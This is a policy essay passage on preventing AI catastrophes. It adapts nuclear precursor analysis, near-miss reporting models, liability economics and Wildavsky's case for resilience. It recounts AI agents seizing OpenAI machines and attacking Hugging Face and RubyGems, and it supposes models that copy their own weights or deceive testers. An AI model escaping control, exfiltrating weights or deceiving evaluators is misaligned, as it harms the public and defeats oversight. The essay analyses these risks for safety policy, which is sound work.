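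The spread of a model's weights is permanent too, but the damage depends on what people do with the copies. If a stolen model is good at breaking into computers, software companies can repair the flaws it exploits, which makes the copies less dangerous. A model that could help design a pathogen might remain dangerous for much longer. An inquiry into the theft would be useful in either case, because other developers could learn how the thieves got in.

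### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

The main reply to the argument is that disasters usually follow less serious events with the same causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made a routine of looking for them. It set up its precursor programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which badly damaged a reactor's core in March 1979. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if more things had gone wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts find them:

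1. Plant operators must report certain events, and a national laboratory screens out about 85% of the reports.
2. An NRC analyst checks the rest, often with a simple calculation that assumes the worst.
3. If an event still looks serious, the analyst takes a computer model of that plant, marks the equipment that failed, and recalculates the chance of core damage.
4. A second analyst reviews the work, and the operator has 30 days to comment if the event qualifies as a precursor.

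The result is the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails. If the other generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the staff then have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore power in time, the chance of core damage is 1 in 500. These numbers are invented, but the NRC gave the same score to a real event at the Catawba plant in 1996. A storm cut off outside power there, and for almost two and a half hours one generator could not supply its equipment.

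Sometimes a safety system is found to have been broken during a period when it wasn't needed. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Either kind of event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

In 2024 the agency received 165 event reports and analysed 24 of them (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). It identified ten precursors, including one from an inspection finding at a plant that had filed no event report. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A database that only counted events would weight all 74 equally.

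The scores also fit the history of the 1970s fairly well. The NRC lists 28 significant precursors from the start of 1973 until the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Their scores add up to about 0.9, so if the estimates were right, these events should have produced roughly one case of core damage, as happened at Three Mile Island. This is weak confirmation, because analysts made the estimates afterwards and two events account for more than three quarters of the total. One was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which the NRC estimates had a 40% chance of leading to core damage.

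An AI version could begin with the agents that took control of some of OpenAI's machines in July 2026. Analysts would list what else had to fail before the agents could copy a model's weights out of the company, then estimate the chance of each failure. But nobody has long records of how often such safeguards fail. An agent that gets around one safeguard may also be able to get around the next, so multiplying the probabilities as if the failures were independent could greatly understate the risk.

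Better near-miss reports would help. In *AI near misses*, Tsipursky proposes a public register in Australia whose entries would explain how someone detected each problem and what prevented greater harm. Analysts would need to know what prevented greater harm to work out how close an event had come to disaster.

### Would a warning come first?

Suppose that each dangerous event turns into a catastrophe with probability p. Otherwise it is a near miss, and someone reports it with probability r. Suppose too that the first report leads to a repair that prevents the catastrophe. An unreported near miss changes nothing, so the outcome depends on whether a catastrophe or a reported near miss happens first:

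chance that catastrophe comes before any report = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × r)

With p at 0.005, or 1 in 200, the results are:

| Share of near misses reported | Chance that catastrophe comes first | Average number of events until a report or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 1 |
| 10% | 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 33% | 67 |
| 0.1% | 83% | 167 |

Incomplete reporting can still be useful. If people report 10% of near misses, a warning comes before a catastrophe about 19 times out of 20. If they report only 1%, the catastrophe comes first one time in three.

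Nobody has measured p or r for AI. The value of 0.005 is close to the NRC's score of 0.006 for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, where the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated and debris might have blocked part of the emergency cooling. Most AI incidents, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, are far less dangerous than that.

The formula assumes that events are independent, with the same p and r each time. In practice, a company with poor containment may also have poor monitoring. Suppose half of all companies are careful, with p at 0.001 and r at 19%, and half are careless, with p at 0.009 and r at 1%. The average p is still 0.005 and the average r is still 10%. The chance that catastrophe comes first is 0.5% for a careful company and 48% for a careless one. The average is 24%, about five times the figure in the table.

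AI agents can also produce many dangerous events at once, as when about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If 20 more events happened between the first report and the repair, the 5% chance of catastrophe would rise to about 14%. And p may increase as models become more capable, so a long run of harmless near misses with older models may make newer ones seem safer than they are.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

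Three Mile Island shows why the assumption that a report leads to a repair matters so much. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A misleading gauge reading apparently led the operators to interfere with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage.

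The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, both investigated. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that the event could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company also identified the danger. But according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, nobody told the companies running similar reactors what their operators should do.

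Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse event, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would have survived if they had left the flow alone, even with the valve open.

Multiplying r by the share of reports that lead to a repair accounts for this. If people report 10% of near misses but only 10% of those reports lead to a repair, the chance that catastrophe comes first rises from 5% to 33%. OpenAI had warnings more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when a team there noticed the agents' messages and internet access.

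Regulators also miss events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied reports of nuclear events for more than four decades, but its staff did not identify a fiscal year 2023 event at a Missouri hospital as a possible "abnormal occurrence" until July 2025. The NRC attributed the delay to an oversight by its staff.

### Failures with no recognisable precursor

A harder objection is that a new kind of failure may not look like a milder version of any known disaster. Precursor analysis fits an event to accident sequences that someone has already modeled. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts must assess them separately. Yet the fire at Browns Ferry has one of the highest scores on the agency's list. Nuclear engineers at least know what core damage is and roughly how it happens, whereas AI researchers disagree about which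 disasters are plausible.

Some failures might produce no near misses. Suppose a model behaved well until it had a chance to copy its own weights to the internet, and then succeeded on the first attempt. For that failure, p would be 1, and the formula would give a 100% chance that catastrophe comes first, however good the reporting is.

Ortega's proposal deals with part of this problem. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. For example, a developer might claim that its model could not find unknown flaws in widely used software. If a customer then used the model to find one, the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours. Someone would need to notice that the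 developer had been wrong about something important, but nobody would need to foresee a particular disaster.

The government could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate, and require all relevant developers to change their procedures. However, Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. The proposal also would not catch a model that deceived its testers, because the claims about that model would still seem true.

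### Paying for harm or preventing it

Companies also have a financial reason to prevent harm if they expect to pay for it afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell compared this incentive with safety rules in two papers that journals published in 1984. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four considerations:

- whether the company or the government knows more about the risk
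- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether it might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run

Suppose an AI company could cause a disaster that does $100 billion of harm, but it has only $20 billion in assets and there is a 50% chance that anyone would successfully sue it. If the disaster happened, the company would pay $10 billion on average, a tenth of the harm. Now suppose a $50 million precaution would lower the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000. The precaution is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the company, so a company that considered only its own costs would not buy it.

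Money can't bring back the dead or recall a model's weights, so the threat of a lawsuit helps with irreversible harm only if it changes what companies do beforehand. Some companies may expect to escape a lawsuit because harm can be hard to trace to them. Outside researchers took four months to link the attack on RubyGems to OpenAI.

Safety rules do not depend on what a company could pay, but officials usually know less than the company does. In Shavell's model (*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, 1983), the regulator can't tell high-risk companies from low-risk ones, so it sets one standard for everyone. Low-risk companies then take too much care and high-risk companies too little. Combining rules with liability is often best, because the rules set a minimum and the threat of lawsuits gives riskier companies a reason to exceed it. But if a company could pay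 for very little of the harm, or is very unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing to the rules in this model.

By these tests, the largest AI risks call for regulation, except that developers know far more about their models than officials do. Officials could reduce that disadvantage with powers to inspect companies and test models before any harm occurs.

### The value of waiting

Economists have also studied when to delay an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions about the natural environment. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. An owner who waits can still clear the forest after learning that it contains nothing of great value, but one who clears it first can't get back any valuable genetic information it contained.

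The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publishing them would bring $100 million of benefits if the model is safe but cause $1 billion of harm if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth $45 million on average (95% of $100 million, minus 5% of $1 billion), so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favour it.

Now suppose that a three-month test would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefits to $90 million. The developer would publish only if the model passed, so waiting is worth $85.5 million. Economists call the extra $40.5 million the quasi-option value, the gain from being able to learn before making an irreversible choice.

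Waiting is worth less if the test is poor. If it caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth $60.5 million, and if it caught none, $35.5 million, which is less than publishing at once. The OECD likewise says that delay improves a decision only if new information will arrive. A pause in AI development would therefore be much easier to justify if researchers used the time to find out something specific.

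Delay can do irreversible harm too. If delaying an AI system means that a medicine arrives a year later, some patients it would have saved will die during that year. A fair comparison has to count those deaths as well as the ones that caution might prevent.

### Powers that officials could use before harm

Officials would need information early enough to prevent the harm, and the authority to act on it.

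| Power | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Find warnings that the company has missed or not reported | Inspectors may lack expertise or grow too close to the staff |
| Compelled evaluation | Reveal dangerous abilities before release | Testers may look for the wrong things, and a model may behave differently in a test |
| Preservation order | Keep the evidence of a near miss | It does not stop the next event |
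| Authority to halt | Stop a test, a training run or a release | Officials have to know about the danger in time |

Nuclear power is an example of constant inspection. The NRC oversees 95 reactors, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's basic programme takes thousands of inspection hours at each one. A similar programme for frontier AI developers could be small because there are far fewer of them, but qualified inspectors would be as hard to recruit as investigators.

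Inspection raises r in the formula. Suppose companies report only 1% of near misses, and inspectors independently find 20%. Officials would hear about roughly 21%, and the chance that catastrophe comes first would fall from 33% to about 2%. Even mediocre inspectors could make a large difference when voluntary reporting is very poor, provided someone acts on what they find. The gain would be smaller if inspectors tended to find the same events companies already reported.

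Compelled evaluation can reveal a danger before it causes an incident. The EU already has some power to test models, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside American developers. These evaluations do the most good before anyone releases or steals a model's weights. Officials can order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own computers, much as California took Cruise's cars off the road, but they can't switch off copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

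A preservation order protects records that, after a near miss, may be the only way to discover how close the event came to disaster. It seems the least useful of the four for preventing harm, since it only protects records. But it places little burden on a company and is easy to reverse, so officials could reasonably issue one on much weaker evidence than they would need to halt the company's work.

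Orders to halt a test would often be unnecessary. Suppose 1 in 1,000 tests would end in disaster if nobody intervened, and officials would stop 90% of those tests but also 2% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 tests they would order about 21 halts, and about 20 of them would be mistakes. If each halt cost $5 million, the policy would cost about $104 million, so it would be worthwhile only if a disaster would cost more than about $116 million. A pandemic would easily exceed that amount, but a stolen password or a flood of spam probably would not. A law could therefore reserve the power to halt tests for those that might cause irreversible harm, and require a quick review of each order.

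Officials would also have trouble defending a halt that prevented an accident, because the company could show how much money it had lost and no accident would have occurred to justify the halt.

### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that this kind of caution could make society less safe, and he defended that view in a letter dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argues that people learn mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. He argues that requiring a guarantee against error before anyone tries something would prevent people from doing anything new, and that the steam engine "would never have survived such a test".

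Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing dangers in advance, with resilience, the ability to recover from the unexpected. People can imagine far more dangers than actually occur. A society that tries to prevent them all will spend money it could have used to recover from the ones it didn't foresee. Costly precautions can also drive out small organisations. People then depend on a few large ones that respond to problems in the same way, so a single mistake can affect everyone.

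If only three AI developers could afford the compulsory evaluations, and all relied on the same tests, a flaw in those tests could let the same dangerous behaviour through at every company. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of Wildavsky's later book *Searching for Safety*, describes the alternative as many people making small experiments, some of which end badly, so that society learns about the hazards before it commits itself.

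That works only if the harm from each experiment stays contained. A factory's new boiler may explode and kill the people nearby, but the explosion doesn't spread to other factories. With a contagious pathogen or a self-spreading AI worm, one experimenter's mistake could affect everyone.

In his letter, Wildavsky accepted guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and he wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience. But he did not think more caution alone could achieve that balance. A proper estimate of risk already includes how bad each outcome would be, so adding extra caution counts that severity twice. Supporters of powers to halt AI work therefore need to show that the expected harm justifies those powers, even if the harm would be irreversible.

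AI is a difficult case for both strategies. Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety* says that anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic. For unfamiliar ones, anticipation is difficult or even impossible, and money may be better spent on a general ability to respond to emergencies. But the worst AI risks are both unfamiliar and catastrophic, so society cannot predict them well or count on recovering from them.

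The two approaches often support each other. Developers can let agents make mistakes on test machines that have no route to the internet, and release new abilities to a few users before offering them to everyone. Governments can fund measures that would help in many emergencies, such as faster vaccine production and quicker repair of software flaws. None of these measures depends on predicting exactly what will go wrong. Compulsory precautions are easiest to justify where an experiment could escape the control of the people running it. After the break-ins of 2026, a developer's assurance that this can't happen is weak evidence.
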